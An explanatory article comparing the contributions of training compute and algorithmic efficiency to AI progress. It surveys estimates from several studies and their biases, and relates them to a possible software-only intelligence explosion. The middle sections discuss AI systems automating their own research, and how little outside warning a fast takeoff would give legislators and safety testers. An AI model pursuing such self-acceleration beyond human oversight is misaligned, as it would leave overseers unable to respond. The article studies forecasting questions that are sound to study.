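# Compute versus algorithms in AI progress, and what the split says about a software-only intelligence explosion

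## Compute, software and the question of takeoff speed

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve, broadly, because developers use more computing power, or compute, to build them and because of software progress, meaning better algorithms, data or training methods that give the same capability for less compute. Several research groups have tried to estimate how much each has contributed. Their answers matter to a larger dispute about how fast progress will be once AI systems can do AI research themselves, because more compute requires chips, factories and power stations, some of which take years to build, while a software improvement can take weeks.

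### Training and the scaling law

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which are set by training. In the main stage, pretraining, a program feeds the network an enormous amount of text, compares its prediction of each next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor.

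Pretraining loss is the average size of the error, so lower is better. Some papers report perplexity instead, which is the same measure on another scale. A loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, which means that the uncertainty about the next token is, on average, equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely candidates.

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, to teach it to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Loss therefore misses part of what makes recent models useful. To capture that part, researchers use benchmarks or the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time,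 that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Training a standard language model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each training token, about two to make the prediction and four to correct the model afterward. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a database of training runs, lists Grok 4's as the largest known, at approximately 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single Nvidia H800, a chip that several Chinese developers use, would take about 16,000 years to do that many operations, even at its peak speed.

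Loss falls with compute in a regular way, and the regularity goes by the name of a scaling law:

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $A$ is a constant and $L_{\infty}$ is a floor that no amount of compute can lower, because ordinary text is partly unpredictable. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows, and it is small for language models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early and influential study, estimated it at about 0.054 using a version of the formula without a floor. With that exponent, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 12 percent, and halving the loss takes about 375,000 times the compute.

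Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line:

$$\log(L(C) - L_{\infty}) = \log A - \alpha \log C$$

Researchers cannot observe the floor directly, so they fit it along with the other constants, as in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025). Sometimes there isn't enough data to determine it. For that reason, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues generally left it out in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), after checking that it made little difference to their estimated rate of progress. The slope can also differ between experimental regimes, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, so the law is a local description of data rather than a theorem.

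### How to read a software gain off the curve

Suppose a developer has an old training method with a loss floor of 1.00. At 10²⁴ FLOP the method reaches a loss of 2.00, and each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the loss above the floor. The developer then finds a better method, say filtering bad text out of the training data, and uses it to train models of several sizes.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, old method | Loss, new method |
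|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.80 | 1.64 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| 10²⁷ | 1.51 | 1.41 |

The new method reaches a loss of 1.80 with 10²⁴ FLOP, where the old one needed 10²⁵, and the old method needs ten times as much compute at every other loss too. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the whole line has moved left by a factor of ten. That factor is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a fixed reference method. With the old method as the reference, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 10²⁷ FLOP, since the old method would need that much to reach the same loss of 1.51.

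If the developer then moves from a 10²⁴ FLOP model trained with the old method to a 10²⁶ FLOP model trained with the new one, effective compute grows 1,000-fold, with a factor of 100 from compute and a factor of 10 from software. Because these factors multiply, their shares have to be calculated from logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Effective compute grew by three powers of ten, two from compute and one from software, so software's share is one third.

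If we divide up the fall in loss itself, from 2.00 to 1.51, software's share depends on the order of the steps. It is about 26 percent if the compute is added before the new method, and 41 percent if the new method comes first. The order makes no difference if we measure progress in logarithms of effective compute.

The same arithmetic works on real estimates. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 7-fold over earlier designs. They estimate that all algorithmic progress in pretraining between 2014 and 2023 gave a gain of roughly 22,000-fold. The transformer's share is therefore log 7 divided by log 20,000 (they round), or about a fifth of the total.

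The table's two lines are parallel, so the gain is tenfold at every scale, but real methods are less regular. If the new method had removed a quarter of the remaining loss with each tenfold increase in compute, its gain would have grown with the size of the run, and any figure for the gain would need to specify the scale. Such an algorithm is called scale-dependent. Distillation, in which a small model trains on the output of a larger one, causes a different problem, which an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter explains. It lets a developer match an existing large model with little compute, so the curve appears to shift left, but it doesn't help the developer surpass the best model it already has. Effective compute therefore overstates the gain from distillation.

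### Three uses of compute

The $C$ in the scaling law covers only a small part of the compute a laboratory uses. Each developer divides one pool of chips among three jobs. Training compute goes into the final runs that produce released models. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas, though published figures for it usually include generating synthetic data and training models that are never released. Inference compute runs the finished models, whether for customers or for the laboratory's own staff.

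*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how AI developers divide that spending between final runs and experiments. Final runs took 9.6 percent at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6 percent at the Chinese developer MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, also Chinese. OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on research compute that year, while MiniMax and Z.ai spent 141 million and 216 million in their most recent reporting periods. Final runs were therefore a minority of spending across a wide range of budgets, though the data cover only three companies. Experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of actual FLOP than of dollars, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

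Inference also uses a large share of compute. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between research and development and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute spending that year at $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference. If final training runs took the same share of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2025 as in 2024, they used about a twentieth of its total compute.

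Training compute limits how capable the next model can be with a given level of software. Experiment compute limits how many ideas researchers can check. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that researchers need compute to learn which of their ideas work, and that compute is useless without researchers to come up with experiments worth running. Inference compute limits how many copies of an AI researcher can work at once. If a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips wants more AI researchers, it has to take chips away from the experiments those researchers would run, unless better software lets each copy run on less compute.

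Most estimates of past progress divide the gains between software and training compute, but the argument about automated research depends largely on experiment compute and inference compute.

### Software-only explosion and gradual takeoff

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three feedback loops that might cause this and gives the delay in each. AI can improve AI software, where the main delay is the time to train a new model, about three months (fine-tuning an existing one takes less). AI can design better chips, but factories then need many months to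 adopt the designs and produce a useful number of chips. AI with robots could also build more chip factories, which takes years.

A software-only intelligence explosion is self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through software alone, with the stock of computing hardware fixed. Progress will probably jump once when AI systems take over research from people, because so much more labour will be available, but an explosion requires each round of improvement to make the next come sooner. In the usual model, this means the returns to software research, r, must exceed 1, so that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles software efficiency. An explosion also requires that extra thinking can make up for experiments that there aren't enough chips to run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure how easily it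 can, using data from four leading laboratories.

In a gradual takeoff, AI systems doing AI research speed up progress only as fast as the hardware base can grow. In Forethought's gradual scenario, hardware delays hold progress to about its 2020 to 2024 pace at first, but it still becomes extremely fast, with doubling times of months or less. Forethought also considers a bumpy case that fits neither definition neatly, in which a software explosion slows after about three orders of magnitude and the hardware loops continue at their own speed.

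### Two inferences from the record

A record dominated by compute seems to point to a gradual takeoff. If most of the gain in capability came from larger training runs, then progress has depended on chips and factories that take time to build even with better software, and fixed hardware would be a bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* models the extreme case, in which software progress has a maximum speed that no amount of added cognitive labour can raise while compute stays constant. But a large share for compute may not mean that progress requires more of it, because the share depends on how fast each input happened to grow. If the developer in the invented example had raised compute 10,000-fold instead of 100-fold and found the same new method, the software share would have been a fifth instead of a third, even though the method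 was just as good.

Large software gains seem to make a software-only intelligence explosion more plausible, but only if they do not depend on more compute. If they don't, and the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, a laboratory full of AI researchers could keep making such gains, and faster, with the chips it already has. It is doubtful that the gains are independent of compute. Developers made the past gains while their training runs were growing about fivefold a year, so the record does not directly show what they would have found on fixed hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) extrapolates from small experiments that two scale-dependent changes could account for most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. If that is right, much of what looks like software progress depended on growing compute.

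### How much warning people would have

The two kinds of takeoff differ most, for people outside the laboratories, in how much warning they give. A takeoff that depends on new hardware would be visible years beforehand in construction sites, power contracts and chip orders. Epoch AI already estimates the laboratories' compute from power disclosures, financial filings and its own analysis of data centres. A software-only explosion would need no new buildings. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models what might happen once AI systems automate AI research, if compute stays constant. Its simulations give a chance of about 60 percent that at least three years of AI progress fit into one year, and about 40 percent that they fit into four months. For ten years of progress, the chances are about 20 percent for one year and 10 percent for four months. The paper rightly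 warns against trusting the exact numbers, but even the milder outcomes would leave legislators and safety testers less time than they ordinarily take.

The size of a training run does not give reliable warning of AI progress either. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, according to Kaplan's figures in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That is under a fifth of the FLOP used to train Grok 4, so ranking models by FLOP alone would place these models below Grok 4, even though it is older.

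Laboratories have better signals internally and have started to release some of them. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures in November 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for the independent evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own curve in December. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes also showing the public how laboratories allocate their compute. But for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, while Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed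 up other developers.

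## How fast algorithms have become more efficient

AI labs keep most of their measurements private, so outside researchers estimate software progress from released models. They usually express a year of progress as the equivalent multiple of compute. Central estimates run from about 1.7 for image classifiers in the 2010s to 57 for recent language models. The researchers used different methods, and some measured different things.

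### The compute needed to reach a fixed score

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a score on a test and list the models that reached it, in order of release. The researcher then removes any model that used more training compute than an earlier one. The remaining models show the smallest amount of compute that had reached the score at each date. A straight line through them, on a graph with a logarithmic scale for compute, gives the factor by which that amount falls each year. If it falls from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²³ FLOP in eighteen months, the factor is about 4.6 a year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls this the "lines on a graph" approach.

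In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown re-implemented popular open-source models and measured how much compute each one needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. They measured accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. According to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, the compute required had fallen 44-fold. It halved every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year.

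Estimates of how fast algorithms have become more efficient depend heavily on which score the researcher picks. Early models could have reached an easy score with somewhat more compute, so later algorithms seem to save little. Early models might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach a hard score, so the saving looks enormous. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the estimated pace can vary about tenfold with the choice of test and score.

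*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, 2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given score fell, using many scores and language models released from 2023 to 2025. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI's database, and scores from an index in which the testing company Artificial Analysis averages ten benchmarks. He fitted a separate line at every fifth point of the index. The median line showed the compute needed falling 16-fold a year. An average weighted towards the scores that many models had reached gave 57-fold.

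The individual lines ranged from 2-fold a year at a score of 50 to about 30,000-fold a year at a score of 45. The line at 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a very large amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band about a week later with far less, by Epoch AI's estimate. xAI had used a lot of compute for the result it got, and the method counts the difference between the two companies as progress over time, even though algorithms had not become ten times better in that week.

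A reader objected that two compute-heavy models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, were driving the whole result. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell only to 44-fold, and the reader withdrew the claim. Scher is still cautious about his headline figures. His overall expectation for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The reader's forecast for one particular score was equivalent to about 13-fold, so the two disagreed less than their argument suggested.

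### Fitting compute and date together

Lines on a graph use only the few models that set a record for low compute. A statistical model can use all of them. It starts from the scaling law, written in terms of parameters and training data instead of compute, and adds an assumption that software improves at a constant exponential rate. Leaving out the floor and the term for parameters, the equation is

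$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}\,(Y - Y_0)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $D$ is the number of training tokens, $Y$ is the release date, $Y_0$ is a reference date and $B$ is a constant. The fit finds β, which is how quickly loss falls as data grows, and β_year, which is how quickly it falls with time when the amount of data stays the same. The ratio β_year/β is then the growth rate of efficiency. If a year's progress lowers the loss as much as a doubling of data would, the amount of data needed for a given loss halves every year. The full model treats parameters in the same way and combines the two into a rate for compute.

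Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu introduced this approach in 2022 for image classifiers. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy on ImageNet halved every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. This means efficiency grew 2.5-fold per year, with an interval of 1.4 to 8. Their central estimate of yearly growth is well above Hernandez and Brown's for the same kind of model, though the interval includes it.

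Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues extended the method to language models. They gathered more than 400 models tested on Wikipedia text or the Penn Treebank, an older standard text collection, and found the loss, date, parameter count and data size they needed for 231 of them. The models date from 2012 to 2023 and cover more than eight orders of magnitude of compute. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation, testing each on models left out of the fit, and kept the one that predicted best. In that version the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3. Over ten years, 2.7 compounds to about 20,000-fold, close to the study's 22,000-fold total. Epoch AI later recalculated the interval with updated data and got a wider range, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

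Some of the rejected versions let the exponents of the scaling law change, so that the effect of algorithms could vary with scale. These versions predicted the left-out models almost as well as the chosen one, so the data could not show whether the saving was the same at every scale.

Benchmarks are the usual alternative to loss, but most become too easy within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. The method assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and that a model scores 50% when the two are equal. Because many models were tested on several of the same benchmarks, the scale can also compare models that were never tested on the same one. GPT-4's estimated capability on this scale is 1.60, and GPT-5's is 2.65.

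They then related capability to training compute:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

The estimate assumes that $C = k \ln F + b$, where $C$ is a model's capability, $F$ is its training compute, $k$ is how much capability rises with compute and $b$ is the quality of the software. The value of $k$ comes only from groups of models that one developer trained at several sizes with the same recipe. Three such groups had enough data, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Their average $k$ was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. With $k$ fixed, $b$ can be calculated for every other model, and among the most capable models it rose by 0.297 units a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about $e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$ a year.

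The paper's estimates range from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold a year, and a later Epoch AI summary gives a range of 2-fold to 50-fold. Most of this uncertainty comes from $k$. The LLaMA 2 models give a $k$ of 0.20 and a rate of 4-fold a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20-fold. When $k$ is lower, the same increase in compute improves capability less, so a given software improvement is equivalent to a larger increase in compute. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

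Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a similar method, with the time horizon in place of a benchmark scale. They measured how the time horizon rose with compute within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and found roughly the same straight-line relationship in both. They estimate software progress at about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 40.

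### Comparing two models

Another estimate compares just two models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. To convert the difference in scores into compute, Epoch AI looked at how MMLU scores rose with pretraining compute among OpenAI's models without reasoning training. It estimated that algorithms became 2 to 5 times more efficient each year.

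Scher checked his trend by comparing two Qwen models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used roughly a tenth of the training compute and scored higher, which is an efficiency gain of about 40-fold a year. The gain does not seem to come only from reasoning training, because the two base models were very close in ability before that stage. But the newer model was more expensive to use, because it cost about as much per token and wrote many more tokens per answer. Part of the saving in training compute therefore came from using more inference compute.

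Comparisons like these are most reliable when the models are years apart. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, and it performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. Compounding that factor of 5 every month for a year would give an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, which is absurd. A comparison over one month almost entirely reflects the difference in skill between the two developers, which has little effect on the yearly rate when the models are five years apart.

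### Falling prices and the cost of the frontier

Better software also reduces the compute needed to run a model, but developers seldom publish how much inference compute their models use. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used prices instead. They collected price lists for April 2024 to November 2025 from the Internet Archive and multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell.

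Their main results are for models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. For these, the cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell 5.3-fold a year. Part of that fall could come from sellers cutting their profit margins, so the researchers repeated the calculation with only open-weight models. Anyone can download and host these, so competition should keep their prices near cost. For these models, the fall was 4.6-fold a year. Removing the effect of cheaper chips, about 1.4-fold a year, left a 3.2-fold annual fall, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. This equals 1.17 log points a year, using natural logarithms. The rate was almost the same on a set of competition mathematics problems.

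The 3.2-fold figure comes from 35 price records for the best-value open models. Across all 72 records for open models, the factor is 0.85, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.7, so there is no measurable gain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were prioritizing something other than a low price on this benchmark, such as speed. That is plausible, but the 3.2-fold rate then describes the best-value models, not typical ones. The rate also varied with the score. Before adjusting for hardware, costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

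Other estimates of how fast prices fall are much higher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites a range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year and explains why it overstates gains in efficiency. Besides changes in hardware and profit margins, the range includes savings from extra training. A developer can distil a large model into a small one, or train a small model for longer than its size would normally justify, and get similar ability at a lower running cost. Tadepalli estimates that using 10 to 100 times more training compute cuts inference compute roughly tenfold, so the price can fall even if total compute does not.

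The price of a fixed capability has fallen, but the best models have become more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark's record-holding model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Price per token was falling, but the record holders were larger and reasoned at greater length. With the cost of a run held constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast. Holding cost constant made much less difference on the mathematics problems and on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs.

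Scher makes a parallel distinction for training. His estimates measure catch-up, which is how soon someone can match an existing capability with less compute. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers can distil the leader's model and already know that the goal is reachable. Measuring efficiency at the frontier requires working out what older methods would have achieved with today's compute, and usually nobody has run that experiment. Catch-up rates help predict how fast a dangerous capability will spread to smaller developers. The frontier rate matters for a laboratory trying to improve on its own best model with a fixed stock of chips, and a catch-up estimate of 57-fold a year is weak evidence about that rate.

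### Why the estimates differ

The main estimates are easier to compare as yearly factors.

| Study | What stays fixed | Central estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image accuracy | 1.7 | Not available |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image accuracy | 2.5 | 1.4 to 8 (95%) |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss on standard text | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.4 (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Time horizon | 3.5 | 2 to 40 (95%) |
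| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmark scale | 6 | 1 to 50 (range across model families) |
| Scher | Benchmark index | 16 (median) or 57 (weighted) | 2 to 200 (80%, for his overall view of 20) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | GPQA Diamond score, inference only | 3.2 | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) |

The highest figures come from recent models and from benchmarks, while the lower ones mostly come from older models or from loss. Some of the increase may be real, because training after pretraining has improved benchmark scores a great deal since 2023, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. But Scher's compute figures generally leave out that later training. He thinks it used less than a tenth of the pretraining compute for most of his models, though some, such as Grok 4, used a lot.

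All the recent training estimates rely on a small number of models, because few leading labs disclose their training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues calculated $k$ from only twelve models. When they tried the lines-on-a-graph method on their own data, they got rates from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. Missing models can also bias the result. OpenAI's o1 was probably the first model to reach Grok 3's level, plausibly with less compute, but Scher couldn't include it because there was no good estimate of its compute. With o1 included, his line would have started lower and fallen less steeply.

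Developers may also train models to do well on particular tests, making later models look more capable than they are. Ho, Denain and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks on which a major laboratory had published a score with benchmarks on which none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps that large, so the difference was not statistically significant. If real, it could still matter, because small differences in capability correspond to large differences in compute. If targeted training had added 0.12 units within a single year, the true rate for that year would be about 3-fold instead of 6-fold. Spread over several years, the effect would be much smaller.

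Distilled models can also inflate the estimates. The 6-fold estimate excludes models the researchers believed were distilled, and including them changed it only to 5-fold. This is reassuring, but laboratories do not always disclose distillation, so some models counted as ordinary may have learned from a larger one.

### Whitfill's objection

The statistical approach assumes that every laboratory has equally good software at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is hard to believe, and that the error could distort the estimates in either direction. He adds a term, ε, to the equation for how much better or worse a laboratory's algorithms are than the average for their date:

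$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}\,(Y - Y_0) - \beta\,\varepsilon$$

Researchers cannot observe ε, so they fit the equation without it. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also use the most data, the estimated effect of data will include some of the effect of algorithms. The estimate of β will then be too high, β_year/β will be too low, and true progress will be faster than estimated. If laboratories with better algorithms instead use less data, perhaps because they can release the best product without a huge training run, the estimate of β will be too low and the estimate of progress will be too high.

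Whitfill simulated a positive and a negative correlation between data and the quality of algorithms, using the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 language-model study. He set true progress at 45% a year. The usual method gave an estimate of 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact estimates depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ, but the simulation shows that an ordinary-looking correlation can change the answer by a factor of two or more.

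He also offers a rough reason to think the published estimate is too high. β is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithm the same and vary only the amount of training, but the 2024 study estimated it at about 0.04. Since β is in the denominator, correcting it alone would make the estimated progress about nine times slower, with the compute requirement halving about every six years instead of every 8.4 months.

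The factor of nine is probably too large. The formula fitted to the experiments included a floor under the loss, which the 2024 study generally left out. That omission alone can shrink the exponent. If only a tenth of a model's loss lies above the floor, an exponent of 0.37 for that part looks like 0.037 for the whole loss. Leaving out the floor also shrinks β_year, so the ratio of β_year to the exponent can stay about the same, as the 2024 study's check suggests. Whitfill calls the comparison a first-pass argument and notes that the two figures could differ for many other reasons. The bias he describes is still a problem, and Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI about his own study, called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

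The best answer so far to Whitfill's objection is to measure the effect of compute within one family of models, where the developer's software is the same. Ho, Denain and colleagues used this method for their 6-fold estimate. They also ran an ordinary regression on compute and date across all developers, which is open to the objection, and found 20-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 7 to 40. The higher figure is consistent with the regression overstating progress, but on a log scale it is only about 1.7 times the family-based rate, and the intervals overlap. The 3.5-fold estimate from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also uses slopes within families, and it is no lower than the 2024 figure.

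This answer is partial because it assumes that a few model families from Meta and Alibaba gain from compute at the same rate as models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Whitfill would prefer experiments in which researchers choose how much compute each algorithm gets. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments of this kind with retrained older designs, although at far smaller scales than commercial models.

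### A best guess of tenfold

In February 2026 Anson Ho wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that his best guess for software progress was about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. This guess covers all training compute, including the compute used after pretraining. He thinks the evidence is too poor for a precise number, but that several different methods are unlikely to agree on a rate of several-fold a year by coincidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4-fold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

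Many of the studies use the same public models and Epoch AI's compute estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A rate of at least 2-fold a year still seems likely, because pretraining loss, benchmark scales and the comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b all support it and don't share all the same weaknesses. The case for 10-fold a year depends more on how much credit to give to training after pretraining, and there is little public data on how much compute that training uses.

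Ho is also uneasy about what a 10-fold yearly gain implies. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model's software should be about a million times more efficient. Their designs do not look different enough to explain that. He suggests that much of the gain came from better training data, and some from a few scale-dependent algorithms.

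## What share of progress came from compute

Software's share of progress depends on how fast training compute grew over the same years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts that growth at 5-fold a year since 2020 for frontier language models, or about 10,000-fold in total among the five largest, and at 4.4-fold a year since 2010 for AI models of every kind. These rates are more certain than the software rates, although some of the figures behind them are guesses. Epoch AI marks its training compute estimate for Claude Opus 4 as speculative and thinks the true value is probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

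### Where the extra compute came from

A developer can put more compute into a training run by using faster chips, using more chips, or running them for longer. Epoch AI measured how fast each of these had grown since 2018 among the largest models of the time.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36 to 1.48 |
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50 to 1.91 |
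| Length of the run | 1.53-fold | 1.37 to 1.71 |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17-fold | 3.74 to 4.62 |

On a log scale, more chips account for about two fifths of the growth in training compute, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for a little over a quarter. Multiplying the three growth rates gives only 3.6-fold a year, because Epoch AI does not know the chip count and run length of every model. For the models where it knows all three factors, their product grew 4.27-fold a year.

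The same growth can also be split into larger budgets and cheaper computing. The cost of frontier training runs has risen 3.5-fold a year and their compute 5-fold, so the compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Larger budgets therefore account for about 78 percent of the growth in compute and cheaper computing for 22 percent. The two splits agree fairly well, since buying more chips and running them for longer both cost money. Budgets are still rising. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

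Run length will probably stop growing before the other two. A developer who wants a finished model by a certain date can start early, with a long run on today's chips and methods, or start late, with a shorter run on better ones. If chips and software together improve at a rate $g$, a run of $T$ years gives effective compute proportional to

$$T\,e^{-gT}$$

which is largest when $T = 1/g$. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold. Then $g = \ln 3 + \ln 1.35 \approx 1.4$, and the longest worthwhile run is about 8.6 months. Run length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, so it should reach that limit around May 2027, though the 90% interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing replaced the longer runs, 5-fold growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold.

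The limit on run length also depends on how fast software improves. At the 10-fold yearly rate that Anson Ho favours, the same formula gives a longest run of only 4.6 months. Fast software progress therefore discourages longer training runs, which are one reason compute has grown.

### The share in logarithms

If software multiplies effective compute by $s$ each year and training compute multiplies it by $c$, then

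$$\text{software share} = \frac{\ln s}{\ln s + \ln c}$$

and compute has the rest. The shares below are arithmetic from the cited inputs. The compute figure in the top row is the one that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* sets against the 22,000-fold software gain.

| Software input | Compute input | Software share |
|---|---|---|
| 22,000-fold in total (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) | 10,000,000-fold in total | 38% |
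| 3-fold a year (the same study, rounded) | 4.17-fold a year | 43% |
| 3-fold a year | 5-fold a year | 41% |
| 10-fold a year (Anson Ho's best guess) | 4.17-fold a year | 62% |
| 10-fold a year | 5-fold a year | 59% |
| 2-fold to 50-fold a year (Ho's 80% interval) | 5-fold a year | 30% to 71% |

The choice between the two software rates changes compute's share of progress by almost twenty percentage points, while the choice between the two compute trends changes it by two or three. Software accounts for more than half of progress only if it improves faster than compute grows, which currently means more than 5-fold a year. Published estimates fall on both sides of that rate.

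### The 46 percent figure for time horizons

To calibrate a model of automated research, Tadepalli credits software with 46 percent of the growth in AI time horizons, attributing the figure to Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. Their paper does not give this figure, which Tadepalli calculated from their estimate of software progress.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* starts from the relation

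$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

where $g_Y$, $g_C$ and $g_A$ are the yearly growth rates, in natural logarithms, of the time horizon, training compute and software efficiency. The slope $\gamma$ is how strongly the time horizon responds to compute when the software stays the same. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families it is about 0.454, which means that ten times the compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times longer.

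The time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so $g_Y$ is about 1.19. Dividing by 0.454 gives growth in effective compute of about 2.6 a year. Subtracting the growth in training compute leaves 1.265 for software, which is their 3.5-fold a year. Tadepalli set this beside compute growth of 4.5-fold a year:

$$\frac{1.27}{1.27 + \ln 4.5} \approx 0.46$$

The confidence interval on the software rate turns into a range of 31 to 71 percent for the share.

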